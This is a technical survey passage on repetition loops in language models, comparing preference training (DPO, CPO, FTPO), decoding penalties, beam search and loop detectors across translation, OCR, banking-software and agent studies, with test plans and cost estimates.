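The nearest evidence of wider transfer comes from machine translation. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, trained ALMA-7B-R, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, to avoid translations that have little to do with the original sentence. They built the pairs in three steps:

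1. The model translated between 2 and 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages: Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese.
2. An automatic measure of shared meaning flagged the worst translations, which became the rejected answers.
3. The model produced 40 new translations of each flagged sentence, and the best one became the chosen answer if it passed the same check.

This gave 16,612 pairs, which they mixed with a similar amount of general preference data. They trained with Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO that has no reference model and adds a likelihood term:

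$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

(The version they used also gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in quality.)

On about half a million new English sentences, the number of flagged translations into the five trained languages fell from 2,994 to 120, or by 96%. The team then had the model translate the same sentences into three languages that had supplied no pairs:

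| Language | Error rate before | Error rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.164% | 0.007% | 96% |
| Italian | 0.256% | 0.007% | 97% |
| French | 0.399% | 0.077% | 81% |

Many of these errors were repetitions, though not necessarily loops that ran to the length limit. The team counted a translation as repetitive if the count of its most common four-word phrase exceeded that of the source's most common one by a margin of two. By this measure, between 58% and 86% of the original errors were repetitive, depending on the trained language, and about 80% were across all the trained languages combined.

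The paper doesn't report what share of the Spanish, Italian or French errors were repetitive, but a rough bound is possible. If the share in French before training was 58%, the lowest among the trained languages, then 0.232% of all French translations were repetitive. Even if every error that remained after training was repetitive, the rate fell to 0.077%, a reduction of two thirds. The same calculation gives a reduction of more than 92% for Spanish and Italian. Unless repetition was much rarer in the new languages, the training must have reduced it there too.

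The model probably learned more than how to handle particular sentences. Of 2,178 English sentences that it mistranslated into Chinese, at most 17 also failed in any one of the other trained languages. Sentences with quotation marks, web addresses or words in capitals were more likely to fail, but which of these features raised the risk varied by language.

This is still a fairly easy test of transfer, because only the target language changed and the new languages use the same alphabet as Czech, German and Icelandic. The improvement also depends on how an error is defined. When Tang, Chatterjee and Garg lowered the threshold for flagging a translation, the reduction in errors in the trained languages shrank from 96% to 87%, and then to 75%.

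Each language needs its own test, as one of their experiments shows. When they removed the likelihood term and trained on the preference term alone, errors fell by between 81% and 95% in Czech, German, Icelandic and Chinese, but rose from 186 to 83,836 in Russian. With both terms, Russian had two errors. Testing only the other four languages would have made the preference-only run look like a success. DPO's reference model might have prevented the increase in Russian, but they didn't test that.

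### New loops after the first repair

After a first round of Antidoom, Liquid AI found that other tokens could start loops elsewhere. A second round on these new loops reduced the loop rate further, but the company gives no figures.

Antidoom trains the model only at positions where it has already started a loop. This training doesn't teach the model how to continue a proof it couldn't continue before. Instead of looping, the model may take a useful alternative or stall in another way.

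A single round of DPO reduced the loop rate too much for most of the loops to have moved to other tokens. The first round seems to remove most of the common triggers but leave the underlying weakness partly in place, so the loop rate can rise again on prompts that produce different triggers.

A team can check for new triggers by counting how many loops each token starts on the same prompts before and after training. A higher count for a token is a sign of new loops. A higher share alone is not, because a token's share can rise when other loops become rarer. Suppose that 10,000 answers contained 1,000 loops before training, of which 240 began with the five most common loop-entry tokens. After training there are 140 loops, and 10 begin with those five. The share of loops that begin with other tokens has risen from 76% to 93%, although their number has fallen from 760 to 130.

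### Bypassing a behaviour or erasing it

A possible explanation for such leftovers is that DPO steers a model around a behaviour without removing the machinery behind it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found this for toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model. They looked at the model's feed-forward layers, whose output can be written as a sum:

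$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's internal state, and $\sigma$ is an activation function (not the logistic function in the DPO loss). Each key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ responds to certain states. The more strongly it responds, the more of the matching value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ the layer adds, which makes some tokens more likely. Lee and colleagues identified value vectors that promote insults and swear words.

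They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic answers, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted $\mathbf{x}$ so that it triggered the toxic value vectors less. The vectors themselves, like every other part of the model, had hardly changed.

To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the key vectors by ten, which made them respond to a wider range of states. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The model had evidently kept its ability to produce toxic text. The researchers suggest that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model favours small, scattered changes of this kind.

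The experiment is limited evidence about DPO in general. Weights aren't multiplied by ten in normal use, so the result doesn't show that toxicity would return by itself. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare DPO with another training method. They cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning added a "wrapper" in the late layers, so DPO may not be the only method that leaves old abilities in place.

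Completely removing the mechanism behind loops would be undesirable, because the tendency to continue a repeated pattern also helps a model fill in a table column or write twelve necessary `endif` lines. The model only needs to avoid entering a loop by mistake and to leave one if it does. A direct test is to start the model's answer with a loop that has already repeated several times and see whether the model continues it. None of the published papers on loop repair reports this test.

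A model trained with DPO can rank new answers by its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) argues that this ranking generalizes poorly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise says that DPO's simplicity comes "at the cost of generalization", and it rates methods with a separate reward model as strong outside the training distribution.

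Separate reward models can also fail outside their training distribution. Kutalev and Markoff trained one on answers from models such as GPT-4 and Llama, then had it judge answers from their own model. It agreed with human assessors 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Ranking is also a different skill from writing, so a model could rank unfamiliar pairs of answers badly and still rarely get stuck repeating text.

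The toxicity experiment and the work on implicit rewards give reason to think a repair could be fragile, although neither is about loops. The best available checks come from models that engineers changed again after the repair.

### Quantization and later training

Cardoso and colleagues quantized two of their DPO-trained models in three ways. FP8 and W8A8 store both the weights and the intermediate results in 8 bits, as floating-point numbers and integers respectively. W4A16 cuts the weights to 4 bits. These are the results on the 496 test pages:

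| Version | Looping pages, 3B model | Quality, 3B model | Looping pages, 7B model | Quality, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not quantized | 1 | 0.921 | 2 | 0.927 |
| FP8 | 1 | 0.912 | 6 | 0.925 |
| W8A8 | 9 | 0.903 | 3 | 0.926 |
| W4A16 | 55 | 0.831 | 8 | 0.903 |

The repair survived FP8 in the smaller model, but at 4 bits that model looped on 55 pages, far more than the 8 on which it had looped before DPO. The differences for the larger model could be chance. (The paper's main results credit the quantized 7B model with two looping pages, but none of the three versions in the detailed results has fewer than three.)

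The toxicity experiment suggests how this could happen. If DPO works through many tiny changes to the weights, coarse rounding can wipe some of them out, because the old and new values of a weight may round to the same number. But quality also dropped sharply at 4 bits, so the rounding may simply have damaged the model. Quantizing the pre-DPO model the same way would help separate the two explanations, but Cardoso and colleagues don't report doing so.

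Training after DPO can raise or lower the loop rate. In *DeLoop*, fine-tuning on successful examples made the agents loop more often, while in Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, reinforcement learning removed most of the remaining loops. Only the reinforcement learning penalized repetition, which probably matters more than the order of the stages.

### Degraded inputs

A model can also look free of loops because the test inputs are too clean. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, Singh (2026) tested ten text-recognition systems on Devanagari, the script used to write Hindi. He rendered 100 Hindi sentences as images and made three damaged copies of each: one blurred, one with noise on 6% of its pixels, and one shrunk to 45% of its size and enlarged again.

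DeepSeek-OCR, a specialized model with 3 billion parameters, did well on the clean images. Its character error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters relative to the length of the correct text, was 3.6%. With noise it was 3.4%. It then rose to 112% on the blurred images and 52% on the low-resolution ones, because a few outputs ran on far beyond the text. Unlimited-OCR, a related model, runs with a rule against repeated n-grams:

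| Images | Model | Median error | Images with error above 50% | Longest output, relative to correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | DeepSeek-OCR | 1.5% | 2 of 100 | 71.6 times |
| Blurred | Unlimited-OCR | 2.4% | 1 of 100 | 3.8 times |
| Low resolution | DeepSeek-OCR | 1.5% | 3 of 100 | 34.2 times |
| Low resolution | Unlimited-OCR | 2.4% | 2 of 100 | 1.2 times |

DeepSeek-OCR was the more accurate of the two on most of the damaged images. Its average error per blurred image was 73.7%, but the longest output alone contributed about 71 of those percentage points. Singh therefore recommends reporting the median and the share of catastrophic failures alongside the average.

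Singh describes DeepSeek-OCR's failures as repetition loops, and an output 71.6 times too long fits that description. But he counted failures by error rate, not with a repetition detector, so some of the five may have been of another kind. Five is also a small number. Even if damage to the image made no difference, all five failures would fall on the blurred and low-resolution copies, or all on the clean and noisy ones, about 6% of the time.

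On 300 real scans of printed words and short phrases, DeepSeek-OCR's error rate exceeded 50% in 89% of cases. Its outputs averaged only 1.1 times the correct length, so most of these failures were misreadings rather than loops. Unlimited-OCR wrote four times too much on average, despite its rule against repeated n-grams, and Singh attributes the excess to hallucination. A test on damaged inputs should therefore record repetition, length and accuracy separately.

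Singh didn't test any model before and after preference training, so the study can't show whether a fix for looping still works on blurred input. Its method is easy to copy, though. A team with scanned pages can blur its existing test set in a few minutes, and a team that works with text can remove line breaks, add typing errors or cut off part of the input.

### A test plan

A team that has repaired its model can cover the main kinds of change with six test sets, none of which should share prompts with the training pairs:

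| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Familiar | new prompts for the trained tasks |
| New task | a task that supplied no pairs |
| New language | a language that supplied no pairs |
| Long answers | correct answers at least four times as long as those in the pairs |
| Damaged inputs | blurred scans, or text with errors and gaps |
| Deployed version | familiar prompts, with the quantization and sampling settings of the live service |

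The original model should first answer 100 prompts from each set. If its loop rate on a set is 3% or more, there is at least a 95% chance that one or more of the 100 answers will loop. A set on which the original model never loops provides little evidence about the repair and needs harder prompts.

The repaired model then needs a larger sample. With six sets, there are six chances for a bad result to slip through. To keep the total risk at 5%, each set can carry a risk of only 0.05/6, or 0.83%. Showing a loop rate below 1% with no loops at all then requires

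$$n = \frac{\log(0.05/6)}{\log 0.99} \approx 476.4$$

or 477 answers per set, each to a different prompt. If the team wants to allow for one loop, it needs 682, and for two loops 861. The last option is the most realistic, because even a model with a true loop rate of 0.2% will produce at least one loop in 477 answers more often than not. The team should choose the number in advance, since adding prompts until a set passes makes it too easy to pass. With 861 prompts per set, the whole plan takes 5,766 answers, including those from the original model.

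This shows whether each loop rate is acceptable, but not whether one set is worse than another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 3%, a team needs about 770 answers in each set, or about 2,320 in each if the rates are 1% and 2%.

Another 100 prompts can test whether the model leaves a loop that has already started. The team writes the start of each answer, including four copies of a looping passage, and counts how often the model stops repeating it. A further 100 should begin with correct repetition that needs to continue, such as a table column in which every entry is "yes". A model that stops both kinds of repetition has learned to avoid repetition in general.

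If the model fails on a set of test prompts, its looping outputs can be used to build preference pairs for another round of training. Those prompts then belong to the training distribution, so the next test needs new ones.

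## Decoding and preference training tried on the same task

Most studies of loop repair test either decoding settings or training. Wang and colleagues tried both on a system that explains banking software, and Paech and colleagues tried both against overused phrases in fiction. *DeLoop* covers a related case in which agents repeat their tool calls. Only one small test in these studies compares a decoding setting with DPO on the same looping prompts, so the choice between them must also depend on the resources each requires and the kind of output.

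### Three tasks in banking software

The banking system works through batches of 20 transactions. For each transaction, the model lists the methods that the code calls, writes the business rules in prose and turns those rules into a diagram. Wang and colleagues first changed only the decoding and timed complete batches:

| Decoding | Batches | Batches with a loop | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
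| Greedy | 22 | 17 (77.3%) | 91.9 min |
| Beam search, early stopping off | 10 | 6 (60%) | 73.5 min |
| Beam search, early stopping on | 20 | 0 | 27.8 min |

With early stopping on, the search ends as soon as it has five complete answers. The gap between no loops in 20 batches and six loops in 10 would arise by chance about once in 3,000 tests. With early stopping off, beam search may not have helped at all, because the gap between 77% and 60% would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

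The beam width mattered much less. With early stopping on, 5% of batches looped at a width of 3 and none did at 5 or 10. With it off, between 45% and 60% looped at all three widths. Wang and colleagues also calculate the smallest width that should escape a loop 95% of the time, and they report a result of about 3.2. Their own formula and inputs give a different number:

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1 - 0.95)}{\log 0.77} \right\rceil = 12$$

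The formula also treats the share of batches that loop (0.77) as if it were the chance that a single candidate answer loops. The support for a width of 5 therefore comes from the timed batches, not the theory.

For the presence penalty and DPO, the team switched from batches to individual prompts:

| Task | Prompts | Loop rate, untreated | Presence penalty of 1.2 | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
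| Business rules | 30 | 13% and 30% (two tests) | 0% | 0% |
| Method calls | 25 | 60% | ineffective, no figures | 2% |
| Diagrams | 28 | 45% | ineffective, no figures | 0% |

On the business rules, the loop rate was 8% to 15% with a penalty of 0.5 and 1% to 3% with a penalty of 1.0. People rated the completeness and accuracy of the rules 2% higher with a penalty of 1.2 than with no penalty, but 5% lower with a penalty of 2.0.

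### Batches against single prompts

Wang and colleagues tested beam search only on batches and DPO only on single prompts. They write that processing times returned to normal after DPO but give no batch results for it. The business rules were the only test they used for both a decoding setting and DPO, and each scored 0 out of 30.

A rough conversion between the two units is possible. On method calls, DPO reduced looping by about 97%. A rate of 0.6% per answer would explain the untreated batches if each contained 240 calls. If DPO lowered that rate by 97% too, to about 0.02%, then

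$$1 - (1 - 0.0002)^{240} \approx 5\%$$

of batches would still loop. Beam search had no loops in 20 batches, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Either remedy could be the better one.

Like the 2% on method calls, two other figures can't be counts from a single test. A rate of 45% in 28 prompts would be 12.6 prompts, and one loop in 30 prompts is 3.3%, so a single test of that size can't give a rate between 1% and 3%. Wang and colleagues may have averaged several tests, but they don't say so.

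The improvements on method calls and diagrams are far too large to be chance, whatever the exact counts. For the business rules, the strength of the evidence depends on which untreated test is the baseline. Zero loops is a convincing improvement over the test with 9 loops in 30, but compared with the test with 4, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

The larger gap is that the success measure does not cover answer quality. A batch succeeds if it finishes without a loop, so a model that left out half of the business rules would pass. People rated only the answers produced with the presence penalty. Wang and colleagues report no test of general ability after DPO, and no check of whether beam search with early stopping favours short, incomplete answers. In their sample training pair for business rules, the preferred answer is much shorter than the rejected one,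 so completeness is the first thing to check in a model trained this way.

### Why the presence penalty failed on code

Wang and colleagues don't explain why the penalty worked for prose but not for code, though their examples suggest a reason. A presence penalty of 1.2 can end a greedy loop only if the correct continuation starts with an unused token and the loop token's logit exceeds that token's logit by less than 1.2.

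The business rules meet both conditions fairly easily. In the printed example, the model repeats the same six rules about restricted accounts, numbering them past 23, and the answer could end after any of them. The EOS token hasn't appeared, so the penalty multiplies its odds against a used token by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. If EOS and the start of another rule were the only candidates, EOS would become the more likely one after any rule where the model gave it a probability of at least 23% before the penalty.

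In the method lists, the next correct line often starts like an earlier one, with `KbAcct` or `KcAcct`, so the penalty lowers both candidates equally and changes nothing. In the looping answer, the model writes `BizCommonUtil:copyProperties` seven times, then a new valid call, then three more copies, then another valid call, and only then loops permanently. Code often calls a small helper method many times, so the model may have been listing each call as it appeared and ignoring the instruction to list every method once. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't print the code. If it is right, part of the fault is a failure to follow instructions, which DPO can train against but a penalty can't target.

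For the diagrams, suppose that the model gives a surplus `endif` a probability of 90% and the correct `@enduml` 9.9%. The `endif` leads by $\ln(90/9.9)$, or 2.2, in log probability, which a penalty of 1.2 doesn't overcome. The penalty may not reduce the lead at all. Every diagram opens with `@startuml`, so if the tokenizer treats `@` as a separate token, the first token of the correct ending has already appeared and is penalized too.

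Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured the limits of such penalties on a larger scale. They call a position locked when the sampling filter has removed every token except the one that continues the loop. With top-p at 0.9, this happens once the loop token's probability reaches 90%. A presence penalty of 1.2 raises that threshold to 96.8%. They fed eleven models 150 passages, each repeated up to 200 times. In ten of the models, a presence penalty of 1.0 left between 77% and 100% of the passages locked over the last ten repetitions; in the other, Gemma-2-2B, it left 19%. A frequency penalty over the whole text, which grows with every repeat, left none locked in any model.

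### Overused phrases instead of loops

The phrases that Paech and colleagues wanted to remove recur across many separate stories. A loop recurs within one answer, so their results are only indirect evidence here. The comparison itself is better controlled than the banking one, because all the methods worked from the same lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned phrases and the same 1,000 test prompts. DPO and FTPO (the method that trains only a single token position) also used identical pairs. These are the ranges for Gemma-3-12B across the three lists:

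| Method | Phrases removed | Writing score | Long-form score | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 88.8% |
| FTPO | 83% to 92% | 67.3 to 68.9 | 47.5 to 52.3 | 87.6% to 88.9% |
| DPO | 81% to 82% | 54.6 to 63.0 | 26.9 to 36.6 | 84.7% to 86.4% |

The backtracking sampler, which goes back and resamples when a banned phrase appears, removed every banned phrase and scored slightly higher for writing than the untrained model. Banning the first token of each phrase was the worst method, with a writing score of 28 on the longest list of phrases.

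DPO's damage was greatest in the long-form test, in which the model writes stories of about 30,000 tokens. This test is particularly sensitive to repetition, and Paech and colleagues list severe repetition among the faults that DPO and token banning caused. Training against one kind of repetitiveness can therefore produce another. However, they trained DPO on single-token pairs with a $\beta$ of 0.1, and most of the damage disappeared at a $\beta$ of 1.0. The table is a good reason to prefer FTPO for single-token pairs, but it provides little evidence about DPO trained on whole looping answers.

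The sampler slows generation. With 1,000 banned phrases, it reduced throughput by 69%, so the same hardware needed about 3 times as long. With 8,000, it reduced throughput by 96%, so the hardware needed about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures because most users wouldn't need such a long list. Their software also loses some time because it generates text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete.

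Backtracking out of loops should take much less computation than backtracking to avoid a long list of phrases, though nobody has published a test. With a long list, the sampler may go back hundreds of times in one answer, while a loop needs only one correction if the new text doesn't loop again. If the looping span is 20 tokens long and the detector waits for four copies, each correction discards about 80 tokens. In a model that loops on 10% of its answers, that averages 8 tokens per answer.

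The sampler also allows a banned phrase when the model strongly favours it over every alternative. Paech and colleagues tested this by asking for stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler allowed the requested phrases and still removed about 90% of the banned ones from ordinary stories. But the model also strongly favours continuing a loop that has run for a while, so a soft ban would have to act at the loop-entry token, where alternatives are still plausible.

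### Agents that repeat their tool calls

*DeLoop* defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and the same result. The tests used 300 programming-style tasks that supplied no training data. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had to summarise its history whenever that history exceeded 4,096 tokens. The run-time remedy was a blocker that refused a repeated call and returned the earlier result.

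| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Blocker | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a loop penalty | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DPO on 8,000 pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% |

The blocker didn't reduce the share of tasks in which the agent proposed repeating an earlier call, which was 71.3% with the blocker and 69.8% without it. After DPO, the share was 13.6%. DPO also reduced the average number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7, while the blocker barely changed it (14.7).

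This is the strongest evidence that training can do something a run-time rule can't, but the rule tested was weak. It returned a result the agent already had, so the agent had nothing new to react to. A rule that forced the agent to sample a different call might have done better. Keeping the agent's full history, without any training, lowered the loop rate to 29.0%. When an agent repeats itself because a summary has dropped the record of what it did, fixing the summary comes before training or adding a run-time rule.

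DPO raised the share of tasks the 8-billion-parameter agent solved by only 0.8 points, or about two tasks in 300. The versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters each gained about 7 points. Unlike the banking study, *DeLoop* includes general tests of programming, conversation and instruction following, and reports no loss on them.

### When training pays for itself

The banking study gives enough figures for a cost calculation. DPO took 16.8 GPU-hours for the business rules, 15.2 for the method calls and 18.0 for the diagrams, or 50 in total. An untreated batch took 92 minutes on average and a normal one 28, so a complete repair saves 64 minutes per batch. If one GPU serves the model, the training pays for itself after

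$$N = \frac{50 \times 60}{64} \approx 47 \text{ batches}$$

At one batch per working day, that is a little over nine weeks. If four GPUs serve the model, each batch saves four times as many GPU-minutes, and 12 batches are enough. (Wang and colleagues sometimes give 28 minutes as the time for a single transaction instead of a batch. The calculation works either way, because it counts timed runs, whatever a run contains.)

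However, beam search already provides this saving without any training, so DPO should be judged on what it would save beyond that. In the main test, batches with beam search took 27.8 minutes, which leaves DPO nothing more to save. In a separate measurement of overhead, they took 33.2 minutes, compared with 28.0 for greedy decoding. If DPO saved those 5.2 minutes on every batch, it would take 577 batches to make up the training time, or more than two years at one batch per working day.

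Memory may matter more than time. Beam search with a width of 5 needed 62.5 GB to store the intermediate results for earlier tokens, compared with 12.5 GB for greedy decoding. On an 80 GB GPU, beam search therefore leaves 17.5 GB for the model's weights and everything else. A busy server would have to handle fewer requests at once or add hardware, which DPO avoids. Beam search also can't show users an answer as it is being written, because the best candidate may change until the end.

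The 50 GPU-hours don't include building pairs or testing the result. The planned tests for changes in task, language and deployment require 5,766 answers, which would take 3 to 22 hours at the system's normal 2 to 14 seconds per call. Adding 22 hours would raise the break-even point from 47 batches to 68, and each retraining would add to the total hours.

Training can also take less compute than it did here. For its 2.6-billion-parameter model, Liquid AI needed about one hour on eight GPUs to collect the single-token pairs and one to two hours on one GPU to train, a total of about 9 to 10 GPU-hours. The GPUs and models differ, but with the same saving per batch, the savings would offset that compute after about ten batches.

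### Choosing a remedy

It is best to answer the questions below in order, because the early ones are quick and show whether the later ones are necessary. The thresholds in the last rows are rules of thumb.

| Question | Answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| How soon is a fix needed? | today | turn on loop detection, then correct the sampling settings |
| | within weeks | do the same, and save the looping answers for training |
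| Does correct output repeat itself? | rarely | try a penalty |
| | often | use beam search with early stopping, or check each answer and retry |
| Who controls the weights? | someone else | stay with decoding and retries |
| | the team itself | consider training if loops remain |
| How often do loops remain? | under 1 in 1,000 answers | keep detecting and retrying |
| | over 1 in 100 answers | train, if the break-even calculation supports it |

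When loops occur at a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the choice between a decoding fix and preference training depends on how much disruption each loop causes. A retry is a minor inconvenience in a chat window, but a single loop can hold up a whole overnight batch. Rare loops are also hard to collect, so training on them usually means generating the rejected answers with a rule.

Penalties can suppress correct repetition, a harm that a loop detector doesn't register. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which presents the DRY sampler, criticises ordinary token penalties for failing to distinguish harmless reuse from the start of a loop. DRY penalises longer verbatim repeats instead, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. In 160 attempts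 each at a set of 16 copying tasks, two models succeeded 126 and 120 times with their default settings, but only 29 and 17 times with DRY.

Chen and Wang also confirmed that DRY misses loops made of short lines because of its sequence breakers (by default line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks). All 199 loops that DRY missed in their tests had at most seven tokens between breakers. Data files and diagrams contain many of these breakers.

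Their alternative counts how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens and triples the penalty with each repeat. When it replaced DRY's rule, only one of 1,800 structured answers looped to the length limit, and mathematics accuracy stayed at the default level. It still lost about half of the successful copies, with 76 and 62 out of 160. The method exists as a patch for llama.cpp, an open-source engine for running models locally. It looks like the best penalty for structured output, but a task-specific check is safer when the output has to repeat exactly.

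A lower loop rate also doesn't guarantee better text. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested DRY on outputs of up to about 16,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, DRY reduced the loop rate from 95–100% to 27–38% and made the text more varied, but judged quality changed by at most 0.2 points. If reducing loops doesn't improve quality, stronger penalties won't help, and the team needs a more capable model or a shorter task.

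### Using both kinds of remedy

Wang and colleagues leave combinations of remedies to future work, and none of the studies here measures a trained model with and without decoding safeguards. Keeping a loop detector after training is nevertheless easy to justify, because a few loops can use a large share of the computing time. Suppose that a repaired model loops in 1% of its answers, that each loop runs to a limit of 32,000 tokens, and that the other answers average 1,000. The loops then account for

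$$\frac{0.01 \times 32{,}000}{0.01 \times 32{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000} \approx 24\%$$

of all tokens. If a detector stops the looping answers at 1,500 tokens, their share falls to 1.5%.

Penalties are different because they affect every answer. A team that added one as an emergency measure should remove it after training and test whether it is still needed. The team should also measure the trained model's loop rate with the safeguards off. Otherwise, if training didn't fix the looping, a detector or penalty could hide the problem until someone changes the server's settings.

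Training can also make more sampling settings usable. After Liquid AI repaired two models with its Antidoom method, both scored best at temperatures near zero, where they had previously looped most. Low temperatures suit work such as the banking system's, where the same code should produce the same explanation each time. For an operator who had been avoiding loops with a higher temperature, comparing the old and new models at temperature zero overstates the benefit, so it is fairer to compare each model at its own best settings.

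A decoding safeguard can also supply data for preference training. Whenever the sampler built by Paech and colleagues backtracks to avoid a phrase, it records the rejected token and the plausible alternatives at that position, which is the data an FTPO example requires. A server that backtracks out of loops could collect examples from real traffic in the same way. A detector that only stops loops still collects the model's looping answers, but someone then has to find a good answer to pair with each.

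Reinforcement learning is a third route. It also changes the weights, but it scores answers that the model writes during training instead of using fixed pairs. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), which trains a model to answer spatial questions about images, gives a concrete example of such a score. It adds points for correctness and format, and subtracts:

- 3 points if a character repeats at least 50 times
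- 3 points if a word repeats at least 20 times
- 2 points if a span of four or more words repeats at least 10 times

A reward like this applies to new loops the model develops, whereas a fixed set of pairs becomes outdated as the model changes. But this reward also has every weakness of the detector. For example, a correct binary address with 80 zeros in a row would lose 3 points, and the model would learn to avoid writing it.

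The method also needs answers of differing quality to the same prompt. GRPO, the version in *DeLoop*, gets no training signal from a group of answers that all score the same. With a reward for choosing the one correct action, only 2.7% of groups contained answers with different scores, and 52.7% of runs still looped. Penalising repeated calls directly worked much better, though DPO on the agent's own loops had the lowest loop rate. In the video-captioning study that tried both methods from the same starting point, DPO also removed more loops and used far less computing time.

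Liquid AI also cites the computation needed to generate answers during training and the difficulty of setting the rewards. Preference training is therefore the better first attempt for a team whose only problem is looping. A team that already plans reinforcement learning for mathematics or coding can add a repetition penalty to the reward with little extra effort. Liquid AI did this early in reinforcement learning for its 1.2-billion-parameter model, after DPO had already removed most of the loops. This order helps because a model that rarely loops produces more finished answers to compare in the later stage.
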